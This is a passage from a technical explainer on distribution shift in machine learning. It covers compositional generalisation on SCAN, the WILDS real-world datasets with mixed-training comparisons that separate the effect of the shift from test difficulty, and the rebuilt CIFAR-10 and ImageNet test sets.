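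The condition on $h$ is essential because perverse rules that use the pixel may be sparse enough to qualify, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those rules when the colour changes. A learner usually cannot verify the condition, because it does not know which features $f$ uses. When no classifier in the family is perfect and the relevant features match, the test error is at most the lowest achievable training error plus $\lambda$ plus $\epsilon$.

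Aaronson and colleagues also trained linear models to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year and tested them on people in Texas. The models had 711 columns of data to choose from, and a penalty set many of their coefficients to zero. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two income classes, peaked at 86.8% when the models used about 102 columns and was 77.3% when they used nearly all of them. Accuracy on new Californians was about 88% in both cases. They present this as an association and not a test of the theorem. A weaker penalty lets the model use more columns but also allows larger coefficients, so the extra columns may not be the only cause of the drop. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% between the models with 672 columns and those with 702, and 30 extra columns seem unlikely to explain all of that.

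Training and test data need some overlap in the relevant features, but they don't have to match exactly. Aaronson and colleagues measure overlap by how much rarer an event can be in training than in testing, considering only events that make up at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test data. Winter pictures were 1% of the bird app's training data and will be half of its test data, a ratio of 0.02, so the guarantee requires about 50 times as many examples as it would without a shift. If there were no winter pictures in training, the ratio would be zero and the guarantee would no longer hold. They acknowledge that this is true of most cases of practical interest, where test inputs may never have occurred in training. Sparsity restores the guarantee when only irrelevant features are new, such as snow in the background when the task is to name a bird. It provides no guarantee for a species with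 markings that no training picture contained, because there the relevant features are new.

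## A held-out word in an artificial language

Anyone who learns the verb "skip" can follow "skip twice" without having heard it before. Researchers call this ability to understand new combinations of known parts compositional generalisation. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested neural networks for it with an artificial language named SCAN. Because they wrote its rules, they could remove a word from nearly all the training data and know that it was no harder than the words they kept. SCAN is a good check on the mixed-training comparison because we know what causes any drop in accuracy.

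### Thirteen words and six actions

A SCAN command is a short instruction in simplified English, and the network has to translate it into a sequence of actions.

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| walk twice | WALK WALK |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| run after look opposite right | RTURN RTURN LOOK RUN |

In this language, the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can each stand alone. These four and "turn" can also take "left" or "right", either directly or with "opposite" or "around" in between, which makes 34 phrases. Each phrase can stand as it is or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102, and "and" or "after" can join any two of those. The total is $102 + 2 \times 102^2 = 20{,}910$ commands.

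Every command has exactly one correct output, so the irreducible error is zero. The rules are also learnable. A system described in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (2021) recovered 20 rules that match the true ones. The four verbs are interchangeable, so swapping "jump" and "walk" throughout the language, along with their actions, would leave the full set of commands and outputs unchanged.

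Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. An output counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right. The best configuration overall, an LSTM (a standard type), trained on a random 80% of the commands and translated 99.7% of the rest correctly. About 37% of all commands contain "jump", so even if every mistake involved that word, the network got at most about 1% of the "jump" commands wrong.

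### "Jump" and "turn left"

In the "jump" split, the training set contains every command without "jump", plus the single-word command "jump". The test set is the other 7,706 commands that contain "jump". The LSTM's accuracy fell to about 0.1%, and the best of the 180 configurations reached 1.2%. In a typical run, the LSTM got only two test commands right, both of which began with "jump and".

The "turn left" split is built the same way. Training includes "turn left" on its own, and the test set is the 1,208 longer commands that contain it, such as "turn left twice and run". The LSTM scored 90.0% on this split. Many other training commands, such as "walk left" and "run around left", also require the action LTURN, so the network had been trained to produce it in many contexts, whereas it had produced JUMP only in response to one word.

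The network's internal representations fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors the LSTM computed for different commands and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", while "jump" was not close to anything relevant. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes a more general measure of whether a network's representations combine the way the commands do.

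Even 90% accuracy does not show that the network had learned the rule. All 45 errors in a typical "turn left" run were on commands that joined another command to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", although "and" works the same way in both.

### Adding commands with "jump"

The "jump" split is a covariate shift in which the test commands never occur in training, so reweighting cannot help. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) point out that a learner who has never seen "jump" with an adverb could reasonably conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. Success therefore depends on both the data and what the learner assumes about new words.

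Lake and Baroni anticipated this objection and gave the network some evidence. They added a few composed commands, such as "jump around left thrice", to the training set and tested on other "jump" commands. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, repeated the experiment with networks that had an attention mechanism, which lets the network look back at particular words of the command while producing each action. Russin and colleagues used a network that processes word meanings separately from word order. Average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

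| Composed "jump" commands added | LSTM (Lake and Baroni) | Attention (Bastings and colleagues) | Attention, no feedback (Bastings and colleagues) | Separate meaning and order (Russin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.7 | 78.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 70.9 | 84.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 61.3 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 15.3 | 88.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| 16 | 70.2 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
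| 32 | 89.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

"No feedback" means that the network does not see the action it has just produced. Russin and colleagues report that the LSTM scored just under 39% with eight added commands. Published figures for it therefore differ, but by either figure it needed far more than eight added commands to do well.

Each column is a series of mixed-training comparisons, and we know that the true difficulty part is zero. The LSTM's error is about 0.3% on familiar commands and 99.9% on "jump" commands. With eight added commands, its error on "jump" commands is still 84.7%, so the estimated shift part is 15 points and the estimated difficulty part is 84. Anyone who did not know the rules of the language would conclude that "jump" is an extremely hard word. The difficulty estimate falls to 10 points with 32 added commands, and to less than one when training covers a random 80%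 of the language. For the attention network without feedback, the estimate is already within about a point of zero with eight added commands.

The LSTM had trouble with "jump" because it saw too few different commands containing the word, not because "jump" examples made up too small a proportion of its training data. Lake and Baroni repeated those examples so that they always made up a tenth of the data, whether there were two different commands or thirty.

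A learner that has the rule "*x* twice means do *x* and then *x* again" would need only one example showing that "jump" behaves like "walk". How many more a network needs depends on the network, since the word is the same in every column. Lake and Baroni read the gradual improvement as a sign that the LSTM was accumulating evidence about particular patterns. The results of Russin and colleagues support this, because changing the architecture cut the number of commands needed to two.

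### Is "jump" a fair test?

Bastings and colleagues doubted that a good score on SCAN means much. A network can do well by translating the command piece by piece, without keeping track of what it has already produced, which may be why removing the feedback often helped. They reversed the task to create NACS, in which the network receives the actions and has to produce a command that would cause them. Any command with the right effect counts as correct.

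With feedback, their best network scored 99.8% on a random split of NACS. On the "jump" split it scored 0.3%, rising to 69.1% with 32 added commands. If we stopped at 32, we would attribute about 31 points to difficulty, although the same type of network can learn nearly all of these items from a larger sample. The attention network without feedback, which had mastered SCAN, reached only 51.2% even on the random split of NACS, so the reversed task is hard for that family of models.

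Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, also suspected that the "jump" split mostly tests how quickly a network can learn a new word. They instead held out combinations of words that appeared often in training. When only "jump around right" was missing from training, the LSTM scored 98.4%, since it had seen "walk around right" and similar phrases many times. When "around right" was missing for every verb, it scored 2.5%, even though it had seen "around left" and "right" in many other commands.

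They then added commands containing "around right" with one verb and tested the network on "jump around right". The network needed 64 such commands to reach about 70% accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 512 commands. The problem therefore persisted with familiar words, and the network needed more examples than it had for a new verb.

### Later attempts

The first improvements in score came from changes in architecture. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) tested convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together. These networks reached 69.2% on "jump" with no added commands, but their accuracy was near zero when the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training. The network built by Russin and colleagues had a median accuracy of 91.0% over 25 runs but a mean of 78.4%, because a few runs failed badly. The runs differed only in their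 random starting values, so the variation looks like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

Another approach is to generate extra training data. *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) trains a model to recombine parts of existing examples, so that "jump" appears in new contexts during training. The generated examples can be wrong. One pairs "look around right and jump around left" with three looks and five jumps, when there should be four of each.

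*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced a score for how much the combinations of words differ between training and test data, and found that accuracy on SCAN fell steeply as the score rose. By 2021 several models were close to perfect on the "jump" split, but according to *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021), most of them scored under 10% on splits designed to make that difference large.

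Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, mostly kept the architecture and changed the training. The network practises on many small tasks in which word meanings keep changing, so it has to work out the current meanings from examples given with each question. A standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, got 99.27% of the "jump" test wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with this method. It still got 100% of the test with longer action sequences wrong with the new method.

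Their explanation is that the method works when it makes the new task resemble the tasks the network has practised. On this account, understanding a word seen only in isolation is no longer out-of-distribution, because the network has done it thousands of times with other meanings. Producing outputs longer than any it has produced before is still out-of-distribution.

The same paper compares networks with people, using invented words that stand for coloured circles or for ways of rearranging them. The 25 participants gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time, and the best network could match the rules perfectly on the same questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that network on 100 randomly generated questions. It always answered 51 correctly, whichever words stood for which colours, but sometimes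 failed on another 24 and always failed on the remaining 25.

Some of these failures may be due to ambiguous questions. On one question that Goodale and Mascarenhas studied closely, the network gave the intended answer for 46% of the assignments of words to colours, and for another 24% it gave an answer that would be right if the words were grouped differently. Ambiguity can't explain their results on repetition, though. The practice tasks had included rules that repeat something two to eight times, and the network could not learn to repeat it nine times, or once. When they retrained the network without the rules that repeat something four times, it could not reliably use those either, though it had practised three and five. Nobody has tested people on these new questions, but it would be surprising if they failed at four repetitions.

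There is less evidence on language models that receive the examples in a prompt. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite an accuracy of 58% for GPT-4 on the coloured-circle task, from the supplement to Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It is also hard to say which combinations would count as held out when a model's training data are secret.

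### New frequencies and new structures in program synthesis

To avoid that problem, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, trained small transformers from scratch on a known set of programs. They listed about seven million arithmetic formulas with up to six operations, such as addition and taking a logarithm. Each model sees 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a formula that reproduces them all.

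They distinguish *density generalisation*, where only the frequencies of familiar kinds of program change, from *support generalisation*, where the test programs come from a region that the training data leaves out entirely, as in the "jump" split.

For density generalisation they drew three samples. The "semantic" sample spreads its programs evenly over the shapes of the functions they compute, and the "syntactic" sample does so over the structure of the code. The "diverse" sample draws evenly from groups of programs that compute the same function. The share of problems solved at the first attempt, in per cent, was:

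| Training sample | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

Voigt and colleagues conclude that semantic training gives high scores on its own test distribution and poor ones on others, while diverse training is robust. Their table includes a model trained on each test distribution, so we can separate the difficulty of a test from the effect of the shift. The semantic model loses 20.6 points when it moves to the diverse test. But a model trained for that test gets only 19.3%, so 11.2 of those points reflect a harder test and 9.4 are due to the shift.

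In the opposite direction, the diverse model scores 11.6 points lower on the semantic test than a model trained for that test, which scores 30.5%. The diverse model's own score drops by only 0.4 points because the semantic test is easier, which masks nearly all of the loss. The case for diverse training is stronger on the syntactic test, where the diverse model slightly outperforms the model trained for it.

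To test support generalisation, Voigt and colleagues trained on the 80% of programs closest to the centre of the collection and tested on the remaining 20%. When they measured closeness by code structure, accuracy was 18.8% on new programs from the inner region and 13.0% on the outer ones. When they measured it by the shape of the function, both figures were 13.1%. They infer that transformers cope well with new behaviour but struggle to write code with a new structure.

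Their comparison has no model trained on the outer programs, so it can't show how much of the 5.8-point drop is due to the shift. Programs with unusual structures may be harder to work out from their outputs even for a model trained on them. The equal scores for new behaviour could also hide a loss from the shift if the outer functions are easier. Both possibilities are realistic, because models tested on their training distribution scored anywhere from 18.4% to 30.5% in the density experiment.

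## Ten real-world datasets and the mixed-training comparison

Lake and Baroni wrote the rules of SCAN, so they knew that "jump" was no harder than "walk". Nobody has that kind of knowledge about photographs of wheat or slides of tumours, so Koh and colleagues had to estimate difficulty when they built WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Each example belongs to a *domain*, such as the hospital that prepared a slide or the camera that took a photograph. In most of the datasets, the test domains do not appear in the training data.

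The table gives the OOD score of a standard model on each dataset, next to a reference score that represents in-distribution performance.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Reference setting | Reference score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Hospitals | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 |
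| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's biological activity | Molecular structures | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | Places, dates and cameras | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Groups of people mentioned | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
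| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Years and regions | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | Countries, urban or rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewers | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repositories | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Most scores are accuracies in per cent. iWildCam uses macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, OGB-MolPCBA uses average precision, and PovertyMap uses the correlation between predicted and actual wealth. For FMoW, CivilComments and PovertyMap, the OOD score is for the worst region or group, and for Amazon it is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues accepted only datasets with a large drop in performance, so the table cannot show how often real shifts reduce performance.

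### Holding the test data fixed

The usual way to measure a drop is to test one model on new examples from $P$ and on examples from $Q$. Koh and colleagues argue that both scores should come from $Q$. In their wheat example, densely packed North American heads are hard to tell apart. A reference score from European fields includes none of that difficulty, so subtracting the OOD score from it attributes all of the difficulty to the shift. If the reference score also comes from North American fields, the difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out, leaving the part of the drop caused by the shift.

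The right reference model needs labelled examples from $Q$, which are often scarce, so they used five different settings:

| Setting | Reference model trains on | Tested on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | $Q$ | $Q$ | A fair comparison needs as much training data from $Q$ as from $P$ |
| Mixed-to-test | $P$ and $Q$ | $Q$ | One model has to fit both |
| Train-to-train | $P$ | $P$ | The test sets may differ in difficulty |
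| Average | All groups | All groups | The worst group may be harder than the average |
| Random split | Shuffled $P$ and $Q$ | Shuffled $P$ and $Q$ | The test data change along with the training data |

To control for the difficulty of the test data, a comparison model must be trained either on the test distribution alone or on a mix of the training and test distributions. None of the ten WILDS datasets had enough data to train on the test distribution alone, so Koh and colleagues used a mix where they could.

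Train-to-train is a reasonable substitute when the training domains are chosen at random from a large pool. In iWildCam, the training set comes from 243 cameras and the test set from 48 others, all assigned at random, so the two sets should be about equally hard. However, random assignment balances difficulty only on average. The model scored 37.4 on a validation set from 32 other cameras, against 31.0 on the test set, partly because the sets contain different species and partly because the validation set was used in choosing the model. The 16-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Koh and colleagues say that a mixed-to-test comparison would be useful here.

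The average setting is a weaker comparison. A model that predicts ratings from Amazon reviews was 71.9% accurate overall but 53.8% accurate for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With 75 test reviews per person, some reviewers would score badly by chance even if all were equally easy to predict. Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th percentile would then be 65.4%, so chance alone would produce about 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap. Some reviewers' ratings may also be harder to predict from their text.

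CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Retraining on one of these groups would be pointless, because all its comments have the same label and a model could score 100% by always giving that label. A model could instead train on all comments that mention one identity, but there were too few of them. Annotators may also have disagreed more about comments that mention some identities than others, which would make those labels noisier.

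Even a mixed comparison was impossible for OGB-MolPCBA, because every molecule in the test set has a core structure that no other molecule in the data shares. There was no second example of any of these structures to train on, so a random split was the best remaining option.

### Splitting the drop on four datasets

Four datasets allowed a full mixed-to-test comparison. Koh and colleagues also report how the original models did on new examples from $P$, so we can calculate both parts of the drop:

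| Dataset | Original model on $P$ | Mixed model on $Q$ | Original model on $Q$ | Drop | Shift part | Difficulty part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 27.5 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 16.3 | 9.7 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 | −3.9 |
| PovertyMap, worse of urban and rural | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

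Koh and colleagues conclude from the mixed-to-test results that the lower OOD scores are not due to harder test sets. The figures for RxRx1 and PovertyMap support this conclusion, but for wheat, half of the drop remained after mixed training.

The wheat images come from 47 sessions, each at one place and time with one camera. The training sessions were in Europe and the 21 test sessions in North America and Australia. For the mixed model, Koh and colleagues moved half of the images from each test session into the training set, removed the same number of European images, and tested on the other half. About a quarter of the mixed model's training images came from the test sessions. More images from those sessions might have raised its score further, in which case 13.8 points overstates the difficulty. But the model trained and tested on images of the same field on the same day, which may have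 helped it more than training on images of other North American fields would have.

The average combines sessions with very different results. In one session in Kansas, accuracy was 48.9% for the original model and 73.3% for the mixed model. The original model scored 28.2 points below its European score of 77.1%, and 24.4 of those points are due to the shift. In one session at Maricopa, also in the United States, the two models scored 16.0% and 34.7%, so only 18.7 of the 61.1 points lost are due to the shift. Koh and colleagues say that the Maricopa photographs have strong contrast and that leaves hide some of the wheat heads. In Saskatoon, Canada, the original model scored 77.1%, the same as in Europe, and mixed training added only about a point.

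The FMoW models trained on satellite images from before 2013 and were tested on images from 2016 onwards. Half of the mixed model's training images came from 2013 or later. The 26.0-point drop in worst-region accuracy is hard to interpret because the worst region changed. Accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8 points, from 69.1% in the earlier images, where it was one of the best regions, to 32.3% in the later ones, where it was the worst. The mixed model got at least 48.6% in every region, so at least 16.3 of those points are due to the shift. The rest could reflect harder images or too few African examples, since the dataset has far fewer images from Africa than from Asia, Europe or the Americas.

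In RxRx1, a laboratory gave cells one of 1,138 genetic treatments, or none, and repeated the experiment in 51 batches. A model has to identify the treatment from a microscope image. The part of the performance drop due to test difficulty is negative because the test batches contain slightly more of the cell type that the models handle best. The easier test therefore hid some of the drop caused by the shift, as in many of the language tasks that Calderon and colleagues studied.

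The share attributed to shift for RxRx1 may be too large, though. Each small well of cells was photographed at two spots, and the mixed comparison put one photograph in training and the other in the test. Most treatments occur in only one well per batch, so the mixed model may have gained partly by recognising wells. The 60% of images that it still got wrong are not impossible to classify either, since the best entrants in an earlier competition on the same test batches achieved nearly perfect accuracy. But their images covered a larger area and had six colour channels instead of three, and they could combine predictions for the two photographs of a well. They also used labels for some test images and exploited regularities in how the laboratory had arranged the treatments, so their success does not show how well a model could do on the WILDS version.

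PovertyMap covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. The mixed model was trained on the usual number of images, drawn from all the countries, and did about as well in the test countries as the original model did in familiar ones. The gap between the two scores is smaller than the variation across different choices of test countries, so it is not evidence that the test countries are easier. Neighbouring villages tend to have similar wealth, and their images can overlap, so training on one village helps a model predict the wealth of those nearby. Koh and colleagues consider this acceptable for familiar countries, since memorising places becomes more useful as labelled data cover more of a country.

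### Tumours in slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 has one of the largest drops in WILDS, from 93.2% to 70.3%, but the comparison is train-to-train, meaning the higher figure comes from held-out data from the training hospitals. The dataset covers only five hospitals. Three supplied the training slides, one supplied slides for choosing the model, and the fifth supplied the test slides. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its slides looked the most distinctive, which might also make them harder to read.

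The reference score is probably too high as well. It was measured on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Each patch is 96 pixels wide, and a new one starts every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches can share two thirds of their area. The central squares, which determine the labels, don't overlap. A test on new slides from the training hospitals would have been fairer.

Koh and colleagues also ran a small mixed-training comparison, moving one of the ten test slides into the training set. This raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. By this comparison, shift accounts for 11.9 points of the accuracy drop and difficulty for 10.3. But patches from the added slide made up less than 2% of the training data, so the mixed model may have been far from the best possible. Koh and colleagues say 82.9% is probably an underestimate.

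Chance had a large effect on these figures. Across ten runs with different random seeds, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the original model and 9.8 in the mixed comparison. Some runs did well at every hospital, but nothing in the training or validation data reliably identified them. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Results varied less between runs elsewhere in WILDS. Leaving out Amazon and CivilComments, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points for OOD scores and 2.0 for reference scores.

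### Police stops in New York

WILDS leaves out several datasets that its creators examined. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, datasets on driving, policing and computational biology either showed no substantial drop in performance or had disparities caused by something other than distribution shift.

The policing data are records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped between 2009 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Koh and colleagues oppose this "stop-and-frisk" policy, which they describe as racially discriminatory, and used the records to study what happens to models trained on such data. The task is to predict whether the officer found a weapon, using 29 facts that the officer could observe beforehand, such as the reason for the stop. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of stops.

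Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression models on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested them on stops from the next two years. They set the threshold for predicting a weapon so that the model caught 60% of the weapons in the test data. Precision, the share of flagged people in each group who had a weapon, was lowest for Black pedestrians and, among the boroughs, in the Bronx. To see whether a shift was responsible, they trained new models on those groups alone, using the same number of stops as for the general model.

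| Training data | Number of stops | Precision for Black pedestrians | Precision for white pedestrians | Precision in the Bronx | Precision in Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All races | 155,929 | 13.5% | 36.2% | | |
| Black pedestrians only | 155,929 | 13.1% | 36.0% | | |
| All boroughs | 69,129 | | | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Bronx only | 69,129 | | | 7.4% | 20.7% |

Specialised training did not help either group, so the gap of almost 23 points between Black and white pedestrians does not come from training mainly on white people. Black pedestrians were already about 64% of the training data, so the general model was trained on roughly 100,000 of their stops. This also makes the test by race weak, because the two training sets are so similar. The test by borough is stronger because only about 29% of the stops were in the Bronx. The specialised model was therefore trained on about three and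 a half times as many Bronx stops as the general one, but it did no better.

Koh and colleagues infer that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. They also cite research showing that, among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were five times less likely than white people to have one. A difference like that can lower precision even if the data are no noisier. Suppose 10% of the people stopped in one group have a weapon and 2% in another, and a model flags 60% of those with a weapon and 5% of those without in both groups. Its precision is then 57% in the first group and 20% in the second, even though the inputs are equally informative about both. By error rate, the second group is easier, because predicting "no weapon" for everyone is wrong 2% of the time there and 10% of the time in the first group.

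If there is extra noise, the experiment cannot show where it comes from. Officers may have stopped Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, or recorded their reasons less carefully. They may also have missed weapons, which would make some labels wrong. Koh and colleagues suggest that more information about each stop or a more flexible model than logistic regression might help. The specialised models still trained on earlier years than they were tested on. If the relation between the recorded facts and weapons changed after 2010, neither model could have learned the new one.

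### Proteins that bind to DNA

Another rejected dataset allowed a test-to-test comparison. The task was to predict where on the genome a protein binds in a given type of human cell. For a protein called MAX, a model trained on other cell types had an average precision of 68.3% on those types and 45.0% on liver cells. A model trained on liver cells scored 57.6% on them, so 12.6 points of the 23.3-point drop come from the shift and 10.7 from the greater difficulty of liver cells.

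When Koh and colleagues instead used each cell type in turn as the test, results for a second protein, JUND, showed a different pattern. Models trained on several cell types scored 54.1% on those types, while models trained on a single type averaged 62.4% on it. The same stretch of DNA can bind the protein in one cell type and not in another, and the model apparently had too little capacity or information to distinguish the cell types. In such cases mixed training would overstate the difficulty, as it does for "soda" and "pop".

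### Training methods for new domains

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training examples and ignores which domain they come from. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use the domains. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on whichever domain has the highest loss. The OOD scores on six of the datasets were as follows:

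| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

On the other four datasets, none of the methods beat ordinary training. The penalties seem to have made the task harder to learn. On OGB-MolPCBA, average precision on the training data was 36.1% with ordinary training, 20.0% with CORAL and 15.9% with IRM. For most datasets, the weakest penalty tried performed best in tuning.

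CivilComments is the exception, but the special features of the three methods contributed little there. Toxic comments are a minority in the training data, and sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised the worst group's accuracy to 69.2%. The versions of CORAL and IRM in the table also used balanced sampling, which accounts for their gains. All the worst-group results remained far below the average accuracy of 92.2%.

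*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled data, in some cases from the test domains, to eight of the datasets. Many methods that used this data did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data, and some did worse.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The WILDS website notes that this update left the labelled data and the metrics unchanged, so old and new scores are comparable in principle, but researchers often change the set-up. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) trains on only 64 of the iWildCam cameras and leaves out one of the FMoW regions. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a lighter version of the iWildCam procedure and warns against comparing its scores with the leaderboard.

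Progress is clearest on Camelyon17. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 88.7% for ordinary training with a pre-trained network, and 96.7% for a new method that draws together the features of similar images from different domains. In *HypCBC* (2026), ordinary training reaches 94.0% on the test hospital, and three alternatives score between 92.7% and 94.1%. Much of the improvement since 2021 therefore came without any special method for new domains. Koh and colleagues got their 70.3% with a network trained from scratch, and they keep a separate leaderboard for pre-trained networks because pre-training adds extra data.

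Progress on the other datasets is less clear. On iWildCam, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* reports a score of 32.7 with its new method, up from 31.3 with ordinary training. The 2021 scores were 31.0 on new cameras and 47.0 on familiar ones, so the new score closes about a tenth of that gap. The network, ResNet-50, is a decade old, so this result doesn't show what the best models of 2026 could do. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns how images vary between domains and trains a classifier to ignore that variation. The method improved on earlier ones by more than 20 points on Camelyon17 but by only about one point on FMoW. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides may be easier to model than changes in land use across the world.

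*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) states that the shift between the Camelyon17 hospitals persists even with strong pre-trained features. This is compatible with the high scores because a network's features can differ between hospitals without causing many mistakes.

The best of the new models gets only 3.3% of the test hospital's patches wrong without having trained on that hospital, so the irreducible error there can hardly be higher than that. The mixed model of 2021 still got 17.1% wrong after training on one of the hospital's slides, so most of its mistakes were avoidable. The 10.3 points attributed to difficulty therefore mainly reflected a weaker model with too few training examples.

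## Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the WILDS datasets, something obvious changes between training and testing, such as the hospital or the continent. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to keep everything the same. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they followed the published recipe for CIFAR-10 to make a second test set, now called CIFAR-10.1. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and produced ImageNetV2. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

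### Following the recipes

The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures that researchers gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Many of these pictures don't show what the noun names, so the team that built CIFAR-10 paid students to pick out suitable ones, checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates.

Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its noun and drew new pictures for the same nouns in nearly the same proportions. This matters because a class name can be a poor guide to the pictures in the class. The most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a test set full of passenger jets would have been a different task. One author did the students' job and chose about 9,000 candidates, looking first at the existing pictures for each noun. Another removed any that seemed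 unclear or broke the original labelling rules. They kept about 2,000 and ran no classifier on them until the set was complete.

For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from roughly the same period as the original set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then confirmed what the pictures showed, as other workers had done for the original. The new set has 10,000 pictures.

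| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | New error rate ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
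| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by a larger factor. The best network's error rate was nearly three times as high on the new images as on the original test set.

### Overfitting, chance or a new distribution

Let $S$ be the old test set, drawn from $P$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from $Q$. Recht and colleagues split the rise in a model's error into three gaps:

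$$R_{S'}(f) - R_S(f) = \underbrace{[R_P(f) - R_S(f)]}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{[R_{S'}(f) - R_Q(f)]}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

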